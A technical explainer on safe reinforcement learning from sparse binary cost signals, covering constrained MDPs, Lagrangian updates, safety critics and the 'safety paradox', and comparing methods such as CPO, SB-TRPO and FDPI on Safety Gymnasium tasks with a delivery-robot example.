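# Learning to avoid violations from sparse binary cost signals

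## What a binary cost signal tells a constrained learner

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward at each step, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to collect more reward. Most of the famous results came from games and simulators, where a bad action does no physical damage, but on a physical machine some of the trials break things. Ray, Achiam and Amodei call this the safe exploration problem in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that constrained reinforcement learning should be the standard way to pose it. In this approach, the designer expresses the task as a reward and the hazards as a separate cost, then seeks the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

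In robotics, the cost is often binary, meaning it is 1 at a step where the robot collides or falls and 0 at every other step. This signal is easy to produce and hard to misread, but a learner with no other knowledge sees only zeros until a violation has already occurred. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call it a posterior measurement of safety. The penalty arrives only after the dangerous action, so the learner has to collect many dangerous samples before it can estimate its future cost.

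### A delivery robot with a collision budget

Suppose a mobile robot is learning to carry parts between workshop benches and earns reward for each delivery. A bumper around its base records 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. A collision ends the episode (one run, from a start to the next reset) because someone has to check the robot and return it to its dock. Similarly, a tilt sensor on a legged robot records 1 when the robot falls, which also ends the episode. Each collision or fall is a violation.

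The usual formal description is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it in two parts. The first is an ordinary decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward. The second part adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is

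maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the cost budget. Achiam and colleagues discount later steps in both totals. Ray and colleagues take plain sums over an episode, which makes the budget easier to read.

The delivery robot's episode stops at the first cost of 1, so the total cost of a run is either 0 or 1, and the expected cost is the probability that a run ends in a collision. A budget of d = 0.01 permits one collision per hundred runs on average, and a budget of 1 would permit any policy. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still be consistently dangerous in one corner of the workshop that the robot rarely visits.

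A budget is easier to set than a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward for every collision. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran up massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out before training which weight corresponds to a given level of safety. A plant manager can judge whether one collision per hundred runs is acceptable, but probably has no basis for judging a penalty weight of 3.7.

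### How the count of collisions steers learning

The most common way to enforce the budget is to let the learner find the weight itself. It maximises J_r − λJ_c, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the current price of one unit of cost in units of reward. After each batch of episodes it adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d))

Here Ĵ_c is the average total cost over the episodes in the batch and η is a step size. Suppose the budget is 0.01, η is 10, and the robot collides in 3 of its last 100 runs. Then Ĵ_c is 0.03 and λ rises by 0.2. If the next 100 runs have no collisions, λ falls by 0.1 and the learner takes slightly more risk. The maximum with 0 keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for crashing.

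Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this rule is integral control, since λ accumulates past excesses over the budget. λ therefore reacts late, because it keeps rising while cost is above the budget and starts to fall only after cost drops below it. In most of the simulated tasks they tried, cost overshot the budget or oscillated around it. They added one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to a rise in cost since the last update, which damped most of the oscillations. All three terms take Ĵ_c as input.

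A trust-region method such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, takes the same measured cost of the current policy and adds an estimate of how much a candidate policy would change it. It then searches for the best candidate that keeps the sum within d and stays close to the current policy. Both quantities come from episodes that the current policy has just run, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes. CPO recomputes its multipliers from scratch at every update instead of carrying them over from the previous one.

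### The safety critic

Ĵ_c grades a whole policy. It gives no hint about whether turning left at this bench, at this speed, is a bad idea. For that, many methods train a safety critic, a function that predicts future cost or the chance of failure from a state and an action. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced one that estimates the probability of future failure by dynamic programming, meaning that it builds each estimate from the estimate for the following step. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same kind of critic, which they first train on recorded failures. In the notation of the delivery robot, its recursion is

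Q(s,a) = E[c + (1 − c)γQ(s′,a′)]

where c is the cost recorded at this step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the robot collides now, c is 1, the second term vanishes and the value is 1. If it does not, c is 0 and the value is whatever the critic predicts for the next step, times γ.

With γ = 1 the recursion unrolls into a sum:

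Q(s,a) = P(fail now) + P(survive now, fail at the next step) + P(survive two steps, fail at the third) + …

A run stops at the first failure, so no two of these events can happen in the same run. Their probabilities therefore add up to the probability that the robot fails at some point in the rest of the episode if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When a run ends with a delivery or a timeout, the value there is 0 because no failure can follow. Suppose the robot enters a doorway, hits the frame with probability 0.02, and otherwise reaches a corridor from which it later collides with probability 0.05. Then Q is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.069. The average of Q over the robot's starting states and first actions is J_c, so with these settings the critic and the budget refer to the same probability.

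Both conditions are needed for the sum to equal the probability of a violation. If a violation did not end the episode and the (1 − c) factor were removed, the sum would be the expected number of unsafe steps, which can exceed 1. If γ is below 1, a later collision counts for less than an immediate one. At γ = 0.95, a collision 20 steps ahead counts for about 0.36. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore call the quantity a discounted probability of violation. A threshold of 0.1 on it can allow an actual probability above 0.1 when the danger is many steps away.

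In practice the critic is a neural network, trained on recorded steps to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the right-hand side of the recursion. The cost c is the only term on that side that comes from the environment, and the rest is the critic's own estimate for the next step.

### Why engineers choose it, and what it leaves out

Thananjeyan and colleagues restrict their CMDP to binary costs because people can supply them more easily than shaped ones. With a bumper that only registers contact, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points to assign to a clearance of 30 centimetres at walking pace, or whether approaching a wall should carry the same penalty as approaching a person. The definition of a violation, such as bumper contact, also stays the same when the task changes. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a learned cost for striking a human would transfer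 between jobs better than a learned reward, since the prohibition holds whatever the robot is building.

Hand-written graded costs have had disappointing results. *AutoCost* (2023) reports several attempts, including a cost on every step towards a hazard, and none gave both zero violations and good task performance across the algorithms tested. Binary costs remain common in new benchmarks. *CRAX* (2026) uses them for exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb, leaving a permitted region and hitting a solid hazard. It uses graded costs for its height limit and for hazard zones, where the cost grows with how far the robot has entered.

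A binary cost signal omits how close the learner came to a violation. A delivery robot that passes a shelf with a centimetre to spare records 0, just like one that passes with a metre to spare, so a policy that narrowly avoids collisions looks as safe as one that never comes close. Distance costs are meant to provide this missing information.

The 1 also doesn't identify which action was at fault. Suppose the robot takes a corner too fast, sees the shelf, brakes hard and hits it anyway. The bumper closes while the robot is braking, which was the right thing to do, but the mistake happened two seconds earlier. The recursion can in principle attribute the cost to the robot's speed at the corner, but only if the data include runs in which the robot took that corner slowly and got through. Some learners get even less information than a bumper provides. *TraCeS* (2025) starts from labels on whole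 trajectories and tries to recover how much each step contributed to the violation.

A binary cost signal also omits severity. Brushing against a cardboard box and hitting somebody's shin at full speed both record a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues deliberately make the same simplification in their experiments by combining all hazards into one indicator, so entering a danger zone, knocking over a fragile vase, or doing both in one step all produce the same cost. A designer who cares about the difference has to add a second cost function with its own budget.

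### Frequent and rare binary costs

Much of the experimental evidence on constrained learners comes from Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark, where costs are binary by default. These costs are quite unlike the bumper's, because the typical hazard is a circle on the floor with no physical substance. A robot that drives into it records a 1 at each step inside, suffers no damage, and carries on until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Learners without a constraint collect tens to hundreds of unsafe steps per episode. The original experiments set a budget of 25 per episode, so a policy that exactly meets it is still unsafe on one step in forty. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), Safety Gymnasium, a later suite in the same style, also assigns costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions and breaking speed limits.

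The difference in information is large. For their simpler robots, Ray and colleagues update the policy after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. A policy that exactly meets its budget records about 750 unsafe steps in that batch. With the same 30 episodes and a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode, the delivery robot's policy would average 0.3 collisions per batch if it exactly met its budget, so most updates would use data with no collisions.

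Frequent costs also provide some of the information missing from a single 1. A robot records more 1s when it crosses the middle of a zone than when it clips the edge, so the episode total is a rough measure of severity. The learner also sees what happens after it enters the zone, including how to get out. If a collision ends the run, the learner gets only one number and no data about what would have happened next.

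Ending the episode at a violation also affects the total reward. The delivery robot loses all its remaining deliveries when it crashes, so it has some incentive to avoid shelves even when λ is 0. If the designer instead gave it a small penalty for every second of the episode, crashing early would reduce the total penalty, and λ would first have to offset that incentive to crash. Neither effect arises in Safety Gym, because a violation never shortens the episode.

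So there is little reason to expect a ranking of algorithms on frequent costs to hold for rare ones. Rankings have differed even between two sets of tasks with frequent costs. In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, where the robot incurs a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state, CPO kept cost close to its limit throughout training, while a method with a slowly adapting multiplier frequently over- or under-corrected. The order reversed on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. Ray and colleagues measured how far cost exceeded its limit, on a scale where an unconstrained learner scores 1. CPO scored 0.593 and two Lagrangian methods scored 0.018 and 0.026, although the Lagrangian methods also earned only about a quarter to a third of the unconstrained learner's reward. The version of CPO that Ray and colleagues tested left out the original's learned failure predictor, which may explain a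 little of the gap, although CPO had nearly met its limits without the predictor in the original experiments.

The legged case is even further from the benchmark. Safety Gym includes a four-legged robot, but Ray and colleagues designed it so that even random actions should keep it upright, and its costs come from the objects around it, so falls have little effect on cost. The experiments of Thananjeyan and colleagues are a closer match for the delivery robot because a violation ends the episode in every task, including obstacle avoidance with a physical surgical research arm. They note that each violation directly cuts off further exploration. They score a method by its task successes per violation over all of training, so the score includes the failures the robot needed in order to learn.

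## Estimating a risk that is recorded only when it happens

The delivery robot's only cost signal comes from its bumper, so it starts training with no data for estimating its collision risk. Its estimate then depends on when the first collision happens, how much the robot can learn from it, and how much of that information it retains during the collision-free runs that follow.

### Before the first collision

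To lower its cost, a learner needs to know how a small change to the policy would change J_c. A policy-gradient method estimates this from the runs it has just made:

ĝ_c = (1/n) Σ_runs Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · C_t

Here n is the number of runs, C_t is the discounted cost from step t to the end of the run, and ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction in the policy's parameters that makes the action at step t more likely. The learner moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the estimated gradient ĝ_c. If no run in the batch contains a collision, every C_t is 0 and so is ĝ_c. The true gradient is still not 0, because some actions are more dangerous than others. The estimate is correct on average because very large values in a few batches offset the zeros in most. With a collision probability of 1% per run and 30 runs per batch, 74% of batches give exactly 0.

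A safety critic doesn't help at this stage. Its first outputs depend on its random initial weights. Since c is 0 at every step and the value at the end of a run is also 0, training moves those outputs towards 0 wherever the robot goes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost advantage as A_C = Q_C(s,a) − V_C(s), which is how much more an action costs than the policy's average in that state. If the critic outputs 0 everywhere, every action has an advantage of 0, so driving at full speed past a glass cabinet gets the same rating as turning slowly away from it. CPO doesn't help either, because its measured cost and its estimated change in cost are both 0. Every nearby policy therefore appears to fit the budget, and CPO selects the one with the most reward.

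Some methods train several critics and treat differences between their estimates as a warning. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that rare events leave some cost estimates based on little data, and it adds a penalty wherever its critics' estimates differ. This can work once the data contain some failures, but if every label so far is 0, the critics are all fitting the same constant and their estimates will tend to match. *COP-Q* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated legged robots. When the safety signal recorded only whether the robot was still up, the critics' estimates differed much less. The method relies on those differences, and it lost its advantage over a simpler one with two independent critics. Training also became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid.

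How long the robot stays in this condition depends on its luck. If each run ends in a collision with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

If each run has a 1% chance of a collision, the chance of seeing no collisions in 100 runs is 37%. A designer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 2,995 runs if the chance of a collision is 0.1% per run.

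The same formula gives an upper bound on p after n runs without a collision. The 95% bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that p is probably below 0.03, which is three times the robot's budget of 0.01. After 30 clean runs, the bound is about 0.10.

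These runs also have to come from one fixed policy. A learner that updates after every 30 runs never collects 299 runs from the same policy, and its older runs are evidence about older policies. Those policies were probably similar to the current one, but approaching one doorway slightly faster can change the risk.

Once collisions do occur, the estimate remains noisy for a long time. The number of collisions in n runs follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of Ĵ_c is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

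√((1 − p)/(np))

For p = 1% and n = 1,000 runs, the relative standard error is 31%, since the expected number of collisions is ten and the actual count typically differs from that by about three. For p = 0.1% and the same number of runs, it is about 100%, so the relative error grows as the policy gets safer. It is also about 100% for p = 1% and 100 runs, the batch size in the earlier multiplier example. A rise in λ after one batch of that size is therefore weak evidence that the policy has become more dangerous.

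### What one collision teaches the critic

Suppose the first collision comes in run 212. The last step of that run has c = 1, which gives the critic its first nonzero target. The recursion then passes the value backwards, so the estimate k steps before the collision becomes γ^k, provided the robot has seen no other outcome from the states leading up to it.

The estimated risk can take many updates to spread from a collision to the steps before it, because the basic method moves it back only one step per update. If the robot keeps its last 100,000 steps in memory and trains on 256 random ones at a time, the single collision step comes up about once in 390 updates. The estimate then has to pass through each earlier step in turn. A neural network speeds this up somewhat, since raising its output for one state also raises it for similar states, although some of those may be safe.

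Even after the critic has converged, the discount factor limits how early its estimates reflect a coming collision. A collision 50 steps away is weighted by γ^50, which is 0.61 for γ = 0.99 and 0.005 for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the critic's estimated cost is close to zero even when the robot is certain to collide in 50 steps.

A delay of 50 steps is realistic for the robot that takes a corner too fast and brakes too late. If it drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at up to 1 metre per second squared, it needs two seconds and two metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a shelf slightly less than two metres beyond the corner. If its controller acts 25 times a second, the collision can come up to 50 steps after the action that caused it.

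By then the robot is braking. In the gradient formula above, C_t is 1 at impact and smaller at every earlier step, so at γ = 0.9 the last braking action counts almost 200 times as much as the decision to take the corner fast. After a single collision, the learner therefore mainly discourages braking in front of shelves. Only further runs can correct this, and they must include other actions in front of a shelf that led to collisions more often than braking did. V_C for that situation is then higher than Q_C for braking, so the advantage of braking becomes negative, as it should be.

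Using the recorded costs directly, without a critic, immediately assigns part of a collision's cost to every earlier step in the run. Many constrained learners instead use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which blends recorded costs with the critic's predictions and shrinks distant costs by a second factor, usually 0.95. With γ = 0.99 and a critic that still outputs 0, a collision's cost has a weight of only (0.99 × 0.95)^50, or about 0.05, 50 steps earlier. GAE relies on the critic's predictions to pass more of the cost back to those earlier steps, which the critic cannot yet do after one collision.

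*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) maps the costs that critics predict in simulated highway driving after learning from recorded drives. The critic trained with only the sparse failure label put nearly all the cost at the final unsafe position and predicted close to 0 elsewhere, including in positions already dangerously near other vehicles.

Such errors matter because many learners adjust the policy by following the slope of the critic's output. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared the slopes of learned cost maps with the true ones in a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car-like robot drives to a goal past hazards. The mean squared error was 0.58 for a standard safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one, which biases its predictions upwards to avoid missing dangers. The conservative critic was better at separating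 safe from unsafe places but a worse guide to which way to steer. A third critic, which applies the bias mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is high, cut the slope error to 0.10. The robot's average cost per episode fell proportionally less, from 5.65 to 5.05, with standard deviations of 2.00 and 1.27.

A learner can also record a violation and still fail to avoid the next one. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example for methods that train the policy inside a learned model of the world. The task has one step and a cost budget of 0. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The model has not been trained on the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the policy picks the unsafe one. The real environment records the violation, and the multiplier λ goes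 up by a fixed amount at every update. But the policy maximises reward minus λ times the predicted cost, and because the predicted cost is 0, raising λ has no effect on the policy. The violations therefore continue while λ rises without limit.

### How clean batches undo the lesson

Even after the learner has connected collisions with the actions that cause them, it has to keep avoiding them, and with a positive budget the multiplier rule makes this harder. If a batch contains no collision, Ĵ_c is 0 and λ falls by ηd.

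This example uses the earlier settings of η = 10, d = 0.01 and 100 runs per batch. Suppose a short cut between two shelves adds 0.06 to the expected reward of a run and carries a 3% risk of collision, while the long way round has no risk. The learner maximises J_r − λJ_c, which favours the short cut when 0.03λ < 0.06, or λ < 2.

Start with λ = 1.95. The robot takes the short cut, collides three times in 100 runs, and λ rises by 0.2 to 2.15. It switches to the long way. The next batch is clean and λ drops to 2.05, and after another clean batch it is back at 1.95. The robot returns to the short cut and collides three more times. If this continues, it has three collisions in every 300 runs, which is exactly the budget. Nothing has malfunctioned. As long as risk earns reward, the rule will steer the robot towards using up its budget. (A real policy changes gradually instead of switching between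 two routes, so the cycle is less tidy.)

A smaller budget d slows the cycle. One collision in a batch of N runs raises λ by η(1/N − d), and each clean batch lowers it by ηd, so it takes 1/(Nd) − 1 clean batches to cancel one collision, whatever the step size η. With N = 100 and d = 0.001, it takes nine.

Small batches add a different error. With 30 runs per batch, a robot that uses the short cut every time still has a 40% chance of a batch with no violations. After such a batch, λ falls even though the policy is at its most dangerous.

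### When the budget is zero

A designer who considers any collision unacceptable may set d = 0. The rule becomes λ ← λ + ηĴ_c. Since Ĵ_c cannot be negative, λ never falls, and batches without collisions leave it unchanged. Each collision adds η/N to λ, or 0.1 with the settings above, so λ effectively counts past collisions. If λ starts near 0, the robot must collide 20 times before it gives up the short cut.

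The collision count also never falls. If the robot collided 500 times while it was still learning to steer, λ is now 50. For the same extra reward of 0.06, it will from then on refuse any route with a collision risk above 0.12%, however well it now drives. *SB-TRPO* likewise argues that Lagrangian methods in general depend heavily on the initial multiplier when the limit is zero, because a small one permits unsafe behaviour and a large one causes lasting overcaution. The controller of Stooke and colleagues is a partial exception, because its term for the current excess falls to zero after a batch with no violations.

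The policy can drift back towards violations even if the multiplier λ never falls. The update multiplies λ by the estimated cost gradient, which is 0 after a batch with no violations if the estimate uses only recorded costs. For that update, the learner follows reward alone, however high λ is. If the most rewarding path runs close to the shelves, the policy moves towards them until the next collision.

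Ma and colleagues argue that a learner given only a binary cost signal cannot reach zero violations, even after it has converged. Because the penalty comes only after a dangerous action, it can teach the learner only while such actions continue. A policy that had stopped committing them would receive no penalty and, in their words, "lose the knowledge about danger". As evidence, they ran CPO and two Lagrangian methods with a zero threshold on four Safety Gym layouts, with five random seeds each. All three methods settled at a low but positive rate of violations, and their accumulated cost kept rising until the end of training. The method Ma and colleagues propose, which uses a safety index based on distance, had a few violations early on and then none.

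The experiments fit the argument, but "cannot" is too strong. The gradient formula uses only the latest batch, while a critic that stores old failures can keep training on them long after the last one. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attributes violations during training partly to critics that underestimate cost. Its method stores the unsafe states the learner has visited and adds an extra cost whenever the learner comes near them again. The *SB-TRPO* experiments also contain a direct counterexample, in which CPO finished one task with an average cost of 0.0.

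### Existing update rules in the SB-TRPO experiments

*SB-TRPO* provides the broadest of these comparisons at a zero budget, testing a new method and ten existing ones on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. In four tasks, a wheeled or point-shaped robot pushes a box or drives to a goal among hazards, and touching a hazard costs 1. In another, a car has to circle inside a boundary, and in the last two, a hopper and a swimmer have to stay below a speed limit. Each method trained for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds, and the ten existing methods had a cost limit of 0. The main measure is the share of episodes with no violations, which is more demanding than average cost.

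The new method addresses a weakness in CPO. When no policy within reach of the current one meets the limit, CPO takes the step that reduces cost the most, regardless of reward. With a limit of 0 this happens often, because on the harder tasks hardly any policy has a cost of exactly 0. *SB-TRPO* illustrates the problem with a two-step example, which for the delivery robot could be choosing whether to enter a storeroom and then how to act inside. Inside, one action may cause a collision and another collects the reward safely. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action. A robot that initially enters half the time can reduce its cost by acting more safely inside or by entering less often. CPO does both, and it never raises the chance of entering, because some small probability of the risky action always remains. Its reward therefore never exceeds half of the best possible.

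The new rule requires less of each update. It calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region (the set of policies close to the current one), requires 75% of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, and with exact calculation, this provably leads to the lowest achievable cost and then to the best reward among the policies with that cost. The proof does not cover the practical version, which uses gradients estimated from samples. If the estimated cost gradient is 0, the practical version updates the policy only to increase reward, as the other methods do.

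The table gives results for one of the harder tasks, in which the point-shaped robot must reach a goal. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies, and FOCOPS is a simpler method related to CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian are the two standard multiplier methods.

| Method, with a cost limit of 0 | Episodes without violation | Average cost per episode | Average reward per episode |
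|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | 8.7 | −2.5 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 0.11 |
| New rule (no limit to set) | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 88 | 6.5 |

The two safest methods earn negative reward, which in this task means the robot tends to move away from the goal. In videos of a similar task with a car, cars trained with CPO and C-TRPO stay out of the area containing the hazards and the goal, while those trained with the high-reward methods drive through hazards. The new rule is a better compromise, but about a third of its episodes still contain a violation. Since the average cost over all episodes is 18, the unsafe ones must average about 56 units of cost, so these are mostly not brief touches.

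Results on the other tasks vary widely. The new rule kept 99% of episodes free of violations when circling, at least 98% in the two speed-limit tasks, and between 66% and 79% in the remaining three. CPO's average cost of 0.0 came from the hopper, where it also earned slightly more reward than the new rule. TRPO-Lagrangian kept an average of 60% of hopper episodes free of violations, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across seeds. This spread suggests that some seeds were almost always safe and others almost never, as one might expect from a multiplier that depends on chance early in training.

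The circling task also showed signs of the drift described above. Policies that had reached nearly zero cost sometimes became unsafe again before recovering. *SB-TRPO* attributes this to the update rule, which doesn't measure how far a safe policy is from becoming unsafe.

Part of the new rule's advantage comes from giving the existing methods a cost limit of 0. When four of them had a limit of 15 instead, C-TRPO on the point-robot goal task fell from 88% to 66% of episodes without violation, but its safe reward, which counts unsafe episodes as 0, rose from −2.2 to 1.2. The new rule has 68% and 1.6, a difference well within the spread between seeds. On the swimmer, however, the limit of 15 reduced CPO from 99% of episodes without violation to 0.1%, because 15 units of cost are far more than that task requires. A designer would have to find a suitable limit for each task by trial, which on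 a physical robot means more collisions.

The main version of the new rule has no critic and works directly from recorded costs. Adding a critic and GAE at the same 75% setting lowered safety on the point-robot goal task from 68% to 51% and raised safe reward from 1.6 to 5.0, which is consistent with GAE's shorter reach. But raising the setting to 80% brought both figures almost back to their levels without a critic, so the critic seems to have changed the balance between safety and reward more than it improved or damaged the learning.

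*SB-TRPO* suggests that sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates may explain part of the remaining violations, since every method falls short on the harder tasks. This is plausible, but no experiment tests it by replacing the binary cost with a denser one. The paper recommends additional safeguards when the robot is in use. It assumes that training happens in simulation or somewhere that violations do no harm, and it treats safe exploration as out of scope. Even with violations allowed during training, and with far more cost signals than a bumper would provide, no method kept more than 89% of episodes free of violations on either goal task.

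## Why the risk estimate worsens as the policy gets safer

A safety critic learns from violations, but an improving policy commits fewer of them. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this problem the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As violating samples (recorded steps with a cost of 1) become rarer in the training data, the critic's estimates become less accurate. The policy relies on those estimates, so it starts to choose actions that are riskier than the critic predicts, and violations return.

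Suppose the delivery robot has learned to pass a glass cabinet slowly and has gone thousands of runs without touching it. Nearly every sample that now trains the critic has a cost of 0. The critic is a single network for the whole workshop, so fitting those zeros can also lower its risk estimate for a fast approach to the cabinet, which the robot no longer tries. Eventually the estimate is low enough that the policy chooses the fast approach to save time, and the robot hits the cabinet. The collision corrects the critic for a while, but the robot is likely to relapse occasionally.

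Learning from rare rewards can start as slowly as learning from rare costs, but it gets easier with success. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) mentions a two-legged robot that falls over repeatedly before it discovers how to walk. Its successes are rare at first, but repeating what worked gives it more of them to learn from. A learner with a binary cost signal has fewer violations to learn from each time it improves. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes a similar shortage of informative events in automated driving.

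The missing data matter most when the critic evaluates actions that the current policy avoids. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. If all the stored data come from a cautious policy that may never grasp the bag, the critic has little data for predicting what happens when another policy drags the bag along the table.

### The error bound

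Yang and colleagues work with a quantity they call the constraint decay function:

F(x) = E[γ^N]

Here N is the step of the first violation when the robot starts in state x and follows its policy, and γ^N is 0 if no violation happens. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 20 steps ahead gives 0.82, and one 200 steps ahead gives 0.13. The delivery robot's critic estimates the same discounted probability of violation, except that it takes an action as well as the state that F takes.

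The simplest way to estimate F(x) is to start K runs from x, follow each one to its first violation, and average γ^N. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Yang and colleagues prove that the expected relative error is at most

(1/√K)|ln γ|σ + (ln γ)²σ²/γ^μ

For γ = 0.99 and K = 100, a policy with μ = 20 and σ = 5 has a bound of about 0.8%. A safer policy with μ = 200 and σ = 50 has a bound of about 190%. The second term accounts for nearly all of the increase, because σ² is 100 times larger and the divisor γ^μ drops from 0.82 to 0.13.

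This is an upper bound, and the actual error can be much smaller. If N roughly follows a bell curve, the standard error is about 0.5% of the true value for the first policy and 5% for the second. The second term of the bound doesn't shrink as K grows, even though the average over more runs converges to the true value. That term arises because the proof goes through γ raised to the average of N instead of comparing the estimate with the true value directly.

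Holding K fixed also understates the problem. A hundred runs take about 2,000 steps with the first policy and 20,000 with the second. A learner limited to 2,000 steps gets about ten runs from the safer policy, which raises the standard error to about 17%. In this example, the estimate therefore does worsen as the policy gets safer, but much less than the jump from 0.8% to 190% suggests.

### When a safer policy has a larger spread

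The bound gets worse with safety only if σ doesn't fall too much as μ rises. Yang and colleagues prove that σ is at least as large for a safer policy under these assumptions:

- Some continuous function measures the distance to a violation and is 0 exactly where a violation occurs. For the delivery robot it could be the clearance to the nearest obstacle.
- No single step changes this distance by more than a fixed amount.
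- The robot starts far from a violation, and the time it takes to cover the first stretch of the distance is only weakly correlated with the time for the rest.
- From the states in question, both policies eventually commit a violation, and N has a finite mean and variance.
- Under both policies, each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the robot closer to a violation.
- "Safer" means that this chance is no higher under the safer policy in any of these states.

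A random walk shows the effect. Suppose a robot moves one step right with probability p and one step left otherwise, and the failure lies L steps to its right. Then

μ = L/(2p − 1) and σ² = 4p(1 − p)L/(2p − 1)³

For L = 10 and p = 0.9, N has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7. At p = 0.6, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 35. (The appendix by Yang and colleagues has L² instead of L in the variance, but the L stretches are independent, so their variances simply add. The conclusion is the same either way.)

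The 50% condition excludes the kind of robot a designer wants, one that moves away from shelves more often than towards them. It also excludes a delivery robot that finishes 99% of its runs without a collision, because N is infinite in most of those runs. For such a robot, the relative sampling error still grows as the risk falls, as with the collision counts earlier, so the paradox doesn't depend on this theorem. The theorem also assumes averages over whole runs, but Yang and colleagues argue informally that the larger variance carries over to the targets of a critic trained by recursion.

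### A second policy that seeks violations

Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) addresses this by training a second policy to cause violations on purpose. The main policy follows feasible policy iteration (FPI), from Yang, Zheng and colleagues' *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It maximises reward where the critic predicts no future violation (a value of 0) and minimises predicted risk everywhere else. Networks rarely output exactly 0, so FDPI treats any value up to 0.1 as safe. With the cost discount of 0.97 used in the experiments, even a certain violation 76 steps ahead falls below that threshold.

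The second policy, called the dual policy, has its own critic and chooses actions that maximise the predicted value of γ^N, which means violating soon and with high probability. FDPI activates it when the main critic rates more than 95% of recent state-action pairs as safe. From then on, the dual policy collects half of the new samples, without increasing the total. In plots of the robots' paths, the main policy goes around the hazards, while the dual policy goes straight through them.

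The mixed data create a new problem, because the main critic should predict what happens under the main policy. FDPI corrects for this with importance weights. If the dual policy reached a state at step t, the sample gets the weight

w = Π_{s≤t} π_main(u_s|x_s) / π_dual(u_s|x_s)

where x_s and u_s are the state and action at step s. The probabilities of moving between states cancel, since both policies control the same robot in the same environment. Suppose the dual policy turns towards a shelf with probability 0.6, and the main policy would do so with probability 0.03. The factor for that step is 0.05, and two such steps in a row give 0.0025. An exact weight for a state would sum over every route by which the robot could have reached it, which is impractical, so FDPI uses only the route it took.

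A product of many small factors quickly approaches 0, and samples with a weight near 0 have almost no effect on the critic. FDPI therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. The limit of 5 in each direction is loose, because at that limit a typical weight still shrinks by a factor of about 150 per step. The violating samples may therefore influence the critic less than their number suggests.

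### What the dual policy changed in experiments

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In eight, a point-shaped or car-like robot navigates, and in the other six, simulated bodies must obey a speed limit. They ran each task with five random seeds, for 2 million steps per run. Averaged over all tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost of the nine methods, and its reward was nearly as high as that of FPI, which had the highest reward.

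The most useful comparison is with FPI, which is FDPI without the dual policy. Near the end of training, violating samples made up less than 1% of FPI's stored data in nearly all tasks. With the dual policy, the share was about ten times higher in most of them. FPI's cost still spiked occasionally in the final stages of training, which fits the pattern of relapses, while FDPI's stayed near zero.

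The table gives the average cost per episode over the last tenth of training, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Cost without dual policy (FPI) | Cost with dual policy (FDPI) | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
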